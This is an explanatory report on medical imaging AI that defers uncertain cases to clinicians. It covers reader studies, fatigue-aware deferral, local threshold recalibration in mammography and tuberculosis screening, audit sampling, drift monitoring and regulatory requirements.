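The 2.7% leaves out interval cancers. That is acceptable for judging whether clearing exams by software would have made outcomes worse, because radiologists had already passed these women's exams as normal. But the figure can't be read as the share of all cancers that the system would miss.

Follow-up also gives an imperfect count of missed cancers. A fast-growing tumour found after screening may have developed since then, and a slow-growing one that was missed may not be found until the next screening round or later. The count also leaves out women who move away or leave the programme, unless a cancer registry records their cancers.

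The Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot is more relevant here, because radiologists read only about a third of the exams and the software cleared the rest. The trial's higher detection rate counts only cancers found at the screening visit. Any cancers in the unread exams would be found later, so only interval cancers and the next round of screening can show how many the software missed.

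## Experiments on the clinicians who receive the deferred cases

A system can also miss disease in the patients it defers, if clinicians misdiagnose them. In the 1,000-patient example, the software defers 28 patients with the disease. Clinicians who detect 90% of these cases miss 2.8 on average, and clinicians who detect 80% miss 5.6. This difference lowers whole-system sensitivity from 95.2% to 92.4%, even though the software, its thresholds and the patients are the same.

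Replays can't detect such a drop, so researchers have to run experiments on people.

### What changes when the easy cases are gone

A replay does allow for the difficulty of each deferred case, since it uses the verdict a clinician actually gave on it. It doesn't allow for changes in how clinicians work once the software takes the easy cases. Five things could change:

- The clinician reads one hard case after another, which could be tiring or could keep the clinician alert.
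- Disease may be more or less common than in an ordinary list. At the invented Hospital B, 13% of deferred patients had the disease, compared with 10% of all patients. A clinician who expects more disease may flag more doubtful cases, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity.
- Fatigue may set in sooner, or at a different time of day.
- The clinician knows that the software was unsure, and may also see its best guess.
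- After months without easy cases, the clinician may lose practice at recognising what normal looks like.

Researchers have measured the effects of fatigue and of messages from the software, but not on clinicians working through deferred cases. The effects of a harder mix of cases, a different share of cases with disease, and lost practice are more speculative. Researchers could measure the first two by having clinicians read the same cases twice, once in an ordinary list and once in a list of only deferred cases. Measuring the effect of lost practice would take a study lasting months or years.

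### Telling people that the software deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people judge a case differently when they know that the software has deferred it. In a non-medical task, 198 people recruited online judged whether there was an animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti.

The deferral rule resembled CoDoC's, and three of CoDoC's developers took part in the study. The software deferred photographs with scores in a middle range, about 1% of some 150,000. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred. Each participant judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each of four messages. The last two figures below are calculated from the published averages.

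| Message with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think that participants expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people looked. If clinicians reacted the same way, a replay would underestimate their accuracy. If their sensitivity rose by 3.5 points, they would find one more of the 28 patients.

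Showing participants the software's prediction lowered their accuracy because they followed it even when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs where the prediction was right and fell by 8.7 points where it was wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the software where it was right, so seeing the prediction had less room to raise accuracy than to lower it.

Whether showing the prediction helps depends on how often the software is right about the cases it defers. The team chose photographs so that it was right on exactly half. With the same gains and losses, showing the prediction would help only if the software were right on more than 63% of deferred cases. A hospital would need to know the software's accuracy on its own deferred cases before deciding whether to show clinicians the prediction.

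Participants also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the software. Without seeing any prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the software got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Deferral helps most when people and software make different mistakes.

Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred. But Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise, so the experiment is better evidence that messages affect performance than that a particular message would help radiologists.

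### Radiologists with and without the AI's output

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, and others with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's probabilities, or with both. For each finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital.

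The main analysis covers two findings, cloudy areas in the lung and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. The AI had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 on these findings, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI's output and a radiologist's estimate reached 0.88.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. When they saw the AI's output, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average their estimates were no closer to the reference standard. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4.0%. A hospital should therefore send the clinical notes with a deferred case.

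The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's output made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its predicted probability was in the middle of the scale. Those middle cases are the ones a deferral rule would send to radiologists. Both experiments are therefore evidence against showing clinicians an uncertain prediction, although the radiologists never received a message that the AI had deferred.

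Agarwal and colleagues attribute the errors to two habits. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The model that fits their estimates best is:

log(odds with AI) = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(odds without AI)

Here the strength of the AI's evidence is measured by how many times more common its output is in patients with the finding than in patients without it. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of the finding at 20%, and the AI's output is four times as common in patients with the finding. If the AI has detected something independent of the shadow, the correct probability is 50%. If it has only reacted to the same shadow, its output adds no information and the correct probability is still 20%. The formula gives about 30% in both cases, which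 is too low in the first and too high in the second.

The team then calculated how best to assign cases, given the AI's output and the cost of radiologists' time. Most patients would go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. This result supports the basic design of systems that defer, but the calculation has the same main weakness as a replay, because the radiologists never worked from a list of only the cases that the rule would assign to a human.

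Training could also change the calculation. If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, many more patients would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) studies the same choice between AI alone, a radiologist alone and both together, but it uses the readings of 159 of these radiologists, so it is not independent evidence about clinicians. In breast imaging, the review *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* also found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

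### How much radiologists differ

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment across 15 types of finding. Without the AI, the radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%, and the middle half spanned 15.3 percentage points. If clinicians at two hospitals differed by 15.3 points on deferred cases, one hospital would find 4.3 more of the 28 diseased patients than the other.

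The real difference between two hospitals is probably smaller than the spread among these radiologists. Most of them read only 30 cases without the AI, so some of the spread is due to chance. Strong and weak readers also average out in a large department, though not in a small hospital with one radiologist on duty at night.

The effect of seeing the AI's output also varied among radiologists. On a scale from 0 to 100, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, compared with average errors of 6 to 14 points without the AI. Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Wrong AI predictions tended to make radiologists less accurate, so software that makes more errors at a new hospital can also make clinicians' own readings less accurate if they see its output.

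Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more either. Yu and colleagues found a strong association between low skill and benefit when they measured both on the same cases, but it disappeared when they used separate cases. A radiologist who does badly on a few cases by chance will usually do better on the next attempt, with or without help. A hospital that tests its clinicians before and after introducing software could easily mistake this improvement for evidence that the software helps weaker clinicians more.

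Behaviour can also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the study of software that reorders the reading list, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. They may have learned when to trust the software or started checking it less carefully, and agreement rates can't distinguish the two. Either way, a test in the first month would not describe their behaviour in the second year. Because the radiologists still read every scan, the study can't show whether they would get out of practice if they no longer read the easy ones.

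### A display that marks uncertain mammograms

Software can also tell clinicians how far to trust each prediction. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammogram display with three zones. Two mark reliable positive and reliable negative predictions. The third marks uncertain ones, for which the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. The radiologists still read every exam, so this is assistance rather than deferral, but the uncertain zone resembles the message that worked best with the wildlife photographs.

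| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With ordinary AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three-zone display | 95.0% | 94.6% |

These gains are large, but the evidence is preliminary. The results come from a conference abstract by Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do. Hall's article doesn't report the number of readers or exams, and its summary lists the sensitivity with the display as 93% instead of 95%.

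Cancer was also far more common in the test than in ordinary screening. A negative predictive value of 66.4% means that about a third of the exams that radiologists called normal had cancer. If their specificity was around 75%, about half of the exams in the test had cancer, whereas in the Spanish and German programmes fewer than 1 woman in 100 had a cancer found at screening. Radiologists may read exams differently when cancer is that common.

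Specificity did not differ significantly between the three ways of reading. In a small study, that result would not rule out a drop in specificity large enough to matter in screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that the display needs to be tested in larger reader studies and more diverse screening populations.

### A deferral rule that follows fatigue

A single clinician's accuracy also varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A drop of that size would add about 28 false alarms among the 252 healthy patients deferred in the 1,000-patient example.

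Like ordinary learning to defer, their method compares the software's chance of being right with the clinician's, but the clinician's chance now depends on the time. Suppose the software has an 80% chance of being right about a scan. If the clinician is right on 88% of such scans at 9 a.m. and 74% at 5 p.m., the software defers the scan in the morning and decides it itself in the afternoon.

They built two versions. One learns a separate deferral rule for each time slot. The other uses a network with a memory, which also receives feedback after each deferred case on whether the clinician was right.

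In the chest X-ray test, the drift was simulated. The team constructed it in four steps:

1. They took a weekly pattern from an earlier study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The earlier study had compared each preliminary report with the final version after a senior doctor's review. The two versions became less similar over each working day, with a partial recovery around midday.
2. They read the averages off the published graphs, doubled the ups and downs and added a little random variation.
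3. They rescaled the result to between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range of accuracy of three radiologists on X-rays from the same collection.
4. Because this drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy swung between about 50% and 100%.

The timing came from real trainees, but nobody had observed diagnostic accuracy drift by that much. Mou and colleagues call the curves a stress test, not an estimate of real performance.

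With the amplified drift, both versions raised the average area under the ROC curve from 0.79 to 0.84 for the general pattern and from 0.77 to 0.81 for a pattern from the emergency department. For a hospital, the fourth step is more informative than these gains, because with drift on a realistic scale the method would have had little or nothing to adjust.

Mou and colleagues ran a test on everyday photographs, using real answers from three people whose accuracy had changed markedly during a labelling session. They found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a rule that ignored time, though the smallest could be due to chance. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding all feedback lowered the second version's score by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing each person's usual pattern in advance, and a new hospital with different clinicians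 and shifts would have to learn its own patterns.

Feedback matters more when people depart from their usual pattern, but in medicine it can arrive too late. A tired radiologist may recover overnight, but it can take months to learn whether they were right to call a mammogram normal.

The simulated radiologist was also equally likely to be right on easy and hard X-rays. If fatigue mainly harms the reading of hard cases, clinicians who receive only deferred cases could lose more accuracy than they would on an ordinary reading list. The method would then let the software decide more of the cases it is unsure about, though a break or a second reader might be safer.

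### Clinicians the software has not met

At a new hospital, the system has no record of how the clinicians read. CoDoC did well with British readers whose verdicts had not been used to tune it, but it did not adapt to each reader. Other methods do. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. During development, the software groups people who make similar mistakes into profiles, and the developers train a model for each profile.
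2. A new user labels a small set of cases with known answers.
3. The software assigns the user to the profile that best matches those labels.
4. For each new case, the profile's model combines the user's verdict with the image and gives a final verdict.

If one profile consisted of radiologists who often mistake cancers for harmless lumps, the model for that profile could learn to overrule their "harmless" readings more often. The software works only with users who score lower than it does on the small set, so it doesn't help clinicians who are better than it is.

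The user judges every case and saves no reading time, so this is not deferral. Pitawela and colleagues report that the method is more accurate than individual users and earlier methods on a range of classification tasks, one of them medical. They also count how often it corrects a user's wrong verdict and how often it overrules a correct one. A hospital would want both numbers, since a clinician who sees correct verdicts overruled may stop trusting the software.

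They assume that new users come from the same population as those in the training data. That is reasonable for a new radiologist at the same hospital, but less so for radiologists in another country. Those radiologists may have trained differently and follow other guidelines, so their mistakes may not match any profile.

Some methods adapt the deferral rule to new clinicians. L2D-Pop, for example, adjusts its rule using a small sample of the new clinician's decisions. As with CoDoC's local tuning, a sample with only 20 diseased patients would leave the clinician's sensitivity very uncertain. If the sample is drawn from ordinary cases, most will be easy, and a clinician who does well on them may do much worse on the cases the system defers.

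## How a hospital can test and recalibrate a system before relying on it

A hospital can learn most of what it needs to know about a system with deferral before any patient depends on it. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, since some systems will fail them.

### Checking the inputs and the separate stages

The hospital should start by comparing its scanners, scan settings and patients with the uses the maker lists. In a study of a Swiss breast screening programme, Blum, Morant and colleagues had to leave out 4,256 exams because one site's machine was incompatible with the software until September 2023 (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The software failed to process another 485 exams, about 2% of those it received, because of technical problems or incomplete images. A triage system that defers to clinicians would have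 to defer all of these exams.

A system may need recalibrating even if it was trained on images from the same brand of machine that the hospital uses. Kheiron Medical Technologies had trained and tested its mammography software, Mia, on images from Hologic machines, among others. But nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model that the screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, was using, and Mia's usual threshold turned out to be far too low there.

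Next, the hospital should test each stage separately. For the measurement stage, it compares the software's readings with reference measurements of the same findings. Suppose the software measures 50 nodules and its volumes are on average 6 mm³ too small, with a standard deviation of 15 mm³. The true bias is probably between 2 and 10 mm³, which is precise enough to decide whether a 100 mm³ threshold needs adjusting. A sample this small can be enough because every nodule provides information about bias, whether or not it is cancer. The hospital should repeat the comparison for each scanner.

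Lundström and Lindvall also suggest testing the software on especially difficult cases and deliberately damaged images to find out how it fails. These belong in a separate test set because they would distort any estimate of how often the software fails.

### A replay, a silent trial and a reading test

Next, the hospital runs the system on its own past cases. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) recommends that each hospital build a test set from a representative sample of its patients, without adding diseased cases, and keep it from anyone who trains the software. Cases for tuning should come from a separate set. For a rare disease, the hospital also needs an extra sample of confirmed cases to estimate sensitivity.

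A silent trial then reveals problems that archived data don't show, such as failed image transfers, unreadable images and a deferral rate that rises at night. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, recommend the same order, followed by fine-tuning the model on data from the silent trial. Fine-tuning produces a new version of the model, which the hospital needs to test on new cases.

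Neither exercise has clinicians read a list of only deferred cases. A hospital can approximate that by collecting the deferred cases from the silent trial and giving them as one list, with the message the system will display, to clinicians who have not seen them. The test is artificial because the clinicians know that no patient is waiting for the result, but it should catch a large drop in accuracy.

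### How many patients it takes

For a percentage p and a margin of error d, the usual formula at 95% confidence is:

patients needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 95% to within 3 percentage points therefore takes 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.03², or 203 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, the hospital would have to include about 20,300 patients to find that many. The last row of this table assumes, as in the 1,000-patient example, that the system defers 28% of diseased patients.

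| What the hospital wants to estimate | Patients who count | Total at 10% prevalence | Total at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate of 28%, within 3 points | 861 of any kind | 861 | 861 |
| Sensitivity of 95%, within 3 points | 203 diseased | 2,030 | 20,300 |
| Clinicians' sensitivity of 90% on deferred cases, within 5 points | 139 diseased and deferred | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |

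Estimating sensitivity takes more patients than estimating the deferral rate, because only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity, while every patient counts towards the deferral rate. Separate sensitivity figures for four scanners would take four times as many diseased patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group. With 100 diseased patients, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 95% is about 4 percentage points.

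Few hospitals will find 203 cancers during a silent trial, so most of the evidence on sensitivity has to come from the replay. An archive may hold that many from the past ten years, but the hospital may since have replaced the scanners that took the older images.

A poor system can still produce zero misses in a test. If a hospital follows up 600 cleared patients and none has the disease, the true rate of disease among cleared patients could still be as high as about 0.5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cleared patients followed up. When the disease is rare, a system can stay under that limit while missing a large share of the patients who have it. Suppose 1,000 patients include 10 with the disease, and the software clears none of the 10. A system that clears a quarter of all diseased patients would still get this result about one time in 18.

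### Limits set in advance

The hospital should write down its acceptance limits before the silent trial starts, when nobody has a result to defend. The limits in this table are invented, but a hospital should report every measure listed.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate, with unreadable images counted separately | Silent trial | Between 22% and 34% |
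| Diseased patients among the cleared | Replay and silent trial, with follow-up | Below 0.5%, with 95% confidence |
| Measurement bias | Paired measurements | Within 5 mm³ for nodules near 100 mm³ |
| Clinicians' sensitivity on deferred cases | Reading test | At least 85% |
| The same figures by scanner and patient group | All of the above | No group far below the average |

The deferral rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, since a drop can mean the software has started to clear patients it used to defer. Results also need checking by patient group, because one threshold can suit some groups much better than others. For example, the tuberculosis program CAD4TB (version 6) had lower specificity in people with a history of tuberculosis and in those aged 41 or older.

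A test with a strict limit and a small sample will reject good systems. In the 1,000-patient example, the software clears 600 patients, 2 of whom have the disease. That miss rate of 0.33% is below the 0.5% limit, but to prove it's below the limit with only 600 cleared patients, the software would have to miss none, which would happen only about one time in seven. With 6,000 cleared patients, it could miss up to 20 and would pass a little more than half the time. A hospital that can't collect that many cases has to accept a looser limit or rely partly on evidence from elsewhere.

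### When the threshold has to move

Some failures are easy to fix because the software still ranks patients well and only the threshold is wrong. In a chest X-ray study cited by Kelly and colleagues, specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. Among 900 healthy patients, the lowest specificity would produce about 391 false alarms, and the highest would produce none.

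In Grampian, researchers ran Mia on three years of past screening exams. Mia was excellent at ranking the exams by likelihood of cancer, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, but it would have recalled almost half of the women at the threshold its maker, Kheiron, had set in advance. Kheiron then set a new threshold using some of the local exams, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer.

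That threshold revealed another problem. On four of the machines, the share of women Mia would have recalled jumped about threefold, on a different date for each machine. Information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software. Mia had not changed, and the human readers' recall rate hardly moved. Kheiron therefore set one threshold for images taken before the upgrade (0.27) and another for those taken after it (0.43), compared with the original 0.11. These are the results on 45,444 exams that had played no part in the tuning and included 303 cancers found at screening:

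| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, local thresholds | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

Recalibrating Mia avoided about 16,000 recalls but caused it to miss 21 more cancers, or about 760 avoided recalls for each additional missed cancer. Mia only classified cases as recall or no recall. A system that can also defer to clinicians would have two thresholds, and both can be wrong.

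Changing the threshold can't fix a system that ranks exams poorly, as Blum and colleagues found in Switzerland. They tested ProFound AI, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 exams from three types of machine. They chose one threshold for all three types, and then a separate one for each.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
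| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With separate thresholds, the program flagged almost a third fewer exams overall and found slightly more cancers. It still missed 8 of 35 cancers on the Philips machine, and the team suggest that a screening programme might have to stop using AI on such a machine. According to an executive at iCAD, the program's maker, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

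With 35 cancers, the true sensitivity on the Philips machine could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. All the figures for separate thresholds are also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds on the same exams it used for the test. It picked those with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives the two equal weight, which would be a poor way to decide which patients to send home unseen.

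### Thresholds for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes already routinely set thresholds locally. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises them to calibrate the score threshold locally, then keep comparing the software with human readers and laboratory results and track the share of images it classifies as abnormal. The Stop TB Partnership lists four approaches: "set and forget", adjusting the threshold in reaction to problems, calibrating it repeatedly, and carrying out a full calibration study. WHO has a toolkit for the full study, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*.

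Repeated calibration is less demanding. A programme picks an initial threshold to suit its aims and its budget for laboratory tests, then adjusts it as results come in. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind developed in Tondo, Manila, and examines whether it was feasible and acceptable there.

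A new version of the software can require a new threshold even if it performs better than the old one. In preliminary results from the Stop TB Partnership, version 7 of CAD4TB outperformed version 6. At a threshold score of 50, sensitivity was 97% with version 6 and 90% with version 7, while the share of laboratory tests saved rose from 30% to 52%. A programme that switched to version 7 and kept the threshold at 50 would miss about three times as many cases. Fehr and Wong, in *Similar performances but markedly different triaging thresholds in three CAD4TB versions*, warn of systematic errors in screening for the same reason.

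Hospitals that screen for cancer can only partly copy this approach, because a missed cancer may take years to be discovered, whereas a sputum test gives a result within days.

### The risks of tuning

If a hospital has 20 local cancers and sets the lower threshold just below the lowest-scoring one, the system clears none of those 20. But if many hospitals did this, 5% of the hospitals would go on to clear at least 14% of future cancers, because their 20 cases happened to score high. With 200 cancers, that 14% would fall to 1.5%. CoDoC's developers reported success with as few as 40 local cases, but a hospital that tunes on so few should test the result on many more.

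Adjusting the threshold often carries a similar risk. If a hospital lowers it after every missed cancer and raises it after every busy month, the hospital will mostly be reacting to chance variation. It should decide in advance how much evidence justifies a change, and test each new threshold on cases that were not used to choose it.

The hospital also needs to find out whether it is allowed to change the threshold. Some products let users choose between settings that the maker has tested. Setting any other threshold, or adding a deferral rule to a product sold as an aid to radiologists, creates a system that no regulator has assessed. In Grampian, the maker set the new thresholds, which is the safer arrangement.

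### Starting small and auditing the cleared cases

A system that passes these tests should still start with a small role. At first, the software can show its output while clinicians read every case. It can then clear only the patients with the lowest scores, perhaps a tenth of the total, on one scanner. The hospital lets it clear more only while the results stay within the limits.

Once nobody routinely reads the cleared cases, the hospital needs audits to find out how many diseased patients are among them. A computer mixes a random sample of cleared cases, unmarked, into the ordinary reading list so that radiologists read them as carefully as the rest. Lundström and Lindvall note that a hospital can also sample more heavily from cases with a higher risk of error. This finds more mistakes for the same effort, but the hospital then has to weight the results to account for the uneven sampling.

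Suppose the system clears 6,000 of 10,000 patients in a year. The hospital audits half of those who scored just below the threshold and one in 20 of the rest. Each audited patient in the first group represents 2 patients, and each in the second represents 20.

| Score | Cleared | Audited | Weight | Diseased patients found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
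| Well below the threshold | 5,000 | 250 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 6,000 | 750 | | 5 | 28 |

The estimated miss rate is 28 out of 6,000, or 0.47%. Without weights it would be 5 out of 750, or 0.67%, which is too high because the audit oversampled risky cases. If the flagged and deferred patients included 980 with the disease, the software cleared an estimated 28 of 1,008 diseased patients, or 2.8%.

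A single patient accounts for 20 of the 28 estimated misses. Finding one diseased patient among 250 is compatible with about 1 to 110 misses in the whole low-scoring group. The hospital should therefore audit low-scoring cases as well as borderline ones, particularly because the software's most confident mistakes have low scores. Mistakes that clinicians happen to report are worth investigating, but they can't be included in this calculation because nobody knows what share of all mistakes they represent.

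Audits also miss disease that radiologists can't see, so the hospital should check the cleared patients' later diagnoses too.

### Watching for changes

Audits are slow, so the hospital also needs measures that don't depend on a diagnosis. The simplest are the shares of patients the system clears, flags and defers each week on each scanner. In Grampian, with the first local threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate would have been 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it. Such a jump would be noticeable within about 100 exams.

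Steady outputs do not prove that the system is still accurate, so the hospital needs other signals too. Lundström and Lindvall suggest logging every case in which a clinician overrules the software. A rise in these cases can mean that the data has shifted or that clinicians disagree with one another. But if nobody reads the cases the software clears, the log will miss the ones it clears wrongly, which are the most dangerous errors.

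A hospital usually can't look inside a commercial product, but it can run other models alongside it and so, in effect, add deferral to a product that has none. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Stanford trained five networks to find bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and used them to monitor two detectors, one of them a commercial product that the FDA had authorised. When the product reports a bleed and at most two of the five networks agree, the monitor advises the radiologist to have less confidence in the result. When the product reports no bleed, the monitor gives this advice only if all five networks disagree.

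The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans. In 138 of them, the commercial product was wrong and all five networks agreed with it, mostly because the bleed was very faint or something else looked like blood. The published counts and accuracies imply that the product missed 532 bleeds and that all five networks also missed 117 of those, so the monitor could not warn about those 117.

When the product reported a bleed, the gain in accuracy from the monitor's warnings outweighed the false alarms at every prevalence the team tried. For scans without a reported bleed, which matter more for clearing patients, the gain outweighed the false alarms only at a prevalence of 30%, close to that of Stanford's emergency patients. At 5%, close to that of its outpatients, the monitor raised false alarms in 1.4% of cases, and the relative gain in accuracy was 0.41%. The team calculated these gains by assuming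 that the radiologist corrects every error the monitor flags.

Building a monitor takes a lot of data. The five networks were trained on up to 18,370 labelled scans, and the benefit of adding more levelled off only after about 10,000. A smaller hospital would have to use a monitor built elsewhere, which could also lose accuracy through distribution shift. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over weeks or months to detect drift. This seems a sensible use for an imperfect monitor, since it relies on a change in the average, so individual warnings can sometimes be wrong.

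### Many outside hospitals or one's own?

Youssef and colleagues argue that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model, so passing a test on one or two of them gives little assurance about the next hospital. The problem is worst for models that use information about how a hospital works. They write that if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Clinicians at different hospitals may also respond differently to the same output, and only a local test can take that into account.

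Some months earlier, Van Calster and colleagues also thought that a single external validation proves little. But they concluded that researchers should test models in many places and measure how much the results vary. In one of their examples, researchers tested a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. From the variation, they calculated that at a new site the area under the ROC curve would probably be between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted. Before collecting any data, a hospital could therefore learn that the predicted risks might be about four times the true risks, or little more than half of them.

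A model can also pass a local test for the wrong reasons. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an area under the curve of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, scanner, urgency of the request and other factors, the area fell to 0.52, close to guessing. At a hospital that sends most patients with suspected fractures to one scanner, such a model could pass every local test until the hospital changed which scanner it used for them. Tests at hospitals with different routines would be more likely to reveal the problem.

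The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Van Calster and colleagues also recommend local validation before use and monitoring afterwards. They cite EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Over about ten years in Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its ability to rank patients by risk did not steadily decline.

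More recent papers try to combine the two positions. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool used beyond its original setting, and says researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the tests to the tool's intended use. A tool for one hospital may need only local tests, including a silent trial, while a tool for many hospitals also needs tests across institutions.

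Testing a system that defers to clinicians requires local data for some figures and combined data from many hospitals for others. A hospital that screens 5,000 people a year at a prevalence of 1% would take about four years to see 203 diseased patients, and by then it would probably have a new version of the software. Most of the evidence on missed disease therefore has to come from many hospitals together. Thresholds, deferral rates and the clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases depend too much on local conditions to be taken from other hospitals. For example, Sharma and Ng (2023) reported promising results for Kheiron's software across several screening programmes and makes of equipment, but it still needed new thresholds in Grampian.

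### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA's rule for radiology triage software (21 CFR 892.2080) covers products that alert clinicians to urgent scans. A product authorised only under this rule may move a scan up the reading queue but may not remove it, and ordinary care remains the default for every case. The maker has to show that the triage is effective, for instance that clinicians see urgent scans sooner, and has to report the software's accuracy without a clinician's input. The test must include enough cases from important patient groups and types of equipment to estimate accuracy for each. Software that gives a result without a specialist, such as IDx-DR, needs a separate authorisation.

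US law also lets a maker obtain approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can include changes for individual sites, so it could cover a locally tuned threshold. Only the maker can submit a plan, so a hospital should ask whether the product has one that covers thresholds. As Fang and colleagues note, the FDA has proposed that makers keep monitoring AI products after hospitals start to use them.

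In the European Union, software that informs a diagnosis normally needs an assessment by an independent body under the Medical Device Regulation, and the maker must keep collecting evidence after the sale. Anyone who modifies a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the maker's legal obligations. That could include a hospital that sets a threshold outside the maker's instructions. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for hospitals that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee them and monitoring how they work, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

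None of these rules specifically requires evidence on deferral. A regulator could ask for it under the general requirements for safety and performance, but no rule requires a maker to publish the deferral rate at several hospitals or the clinicians' accuracy on the deferred cases. A hospital that wants those figures from the maker should make them a condition of purchase.
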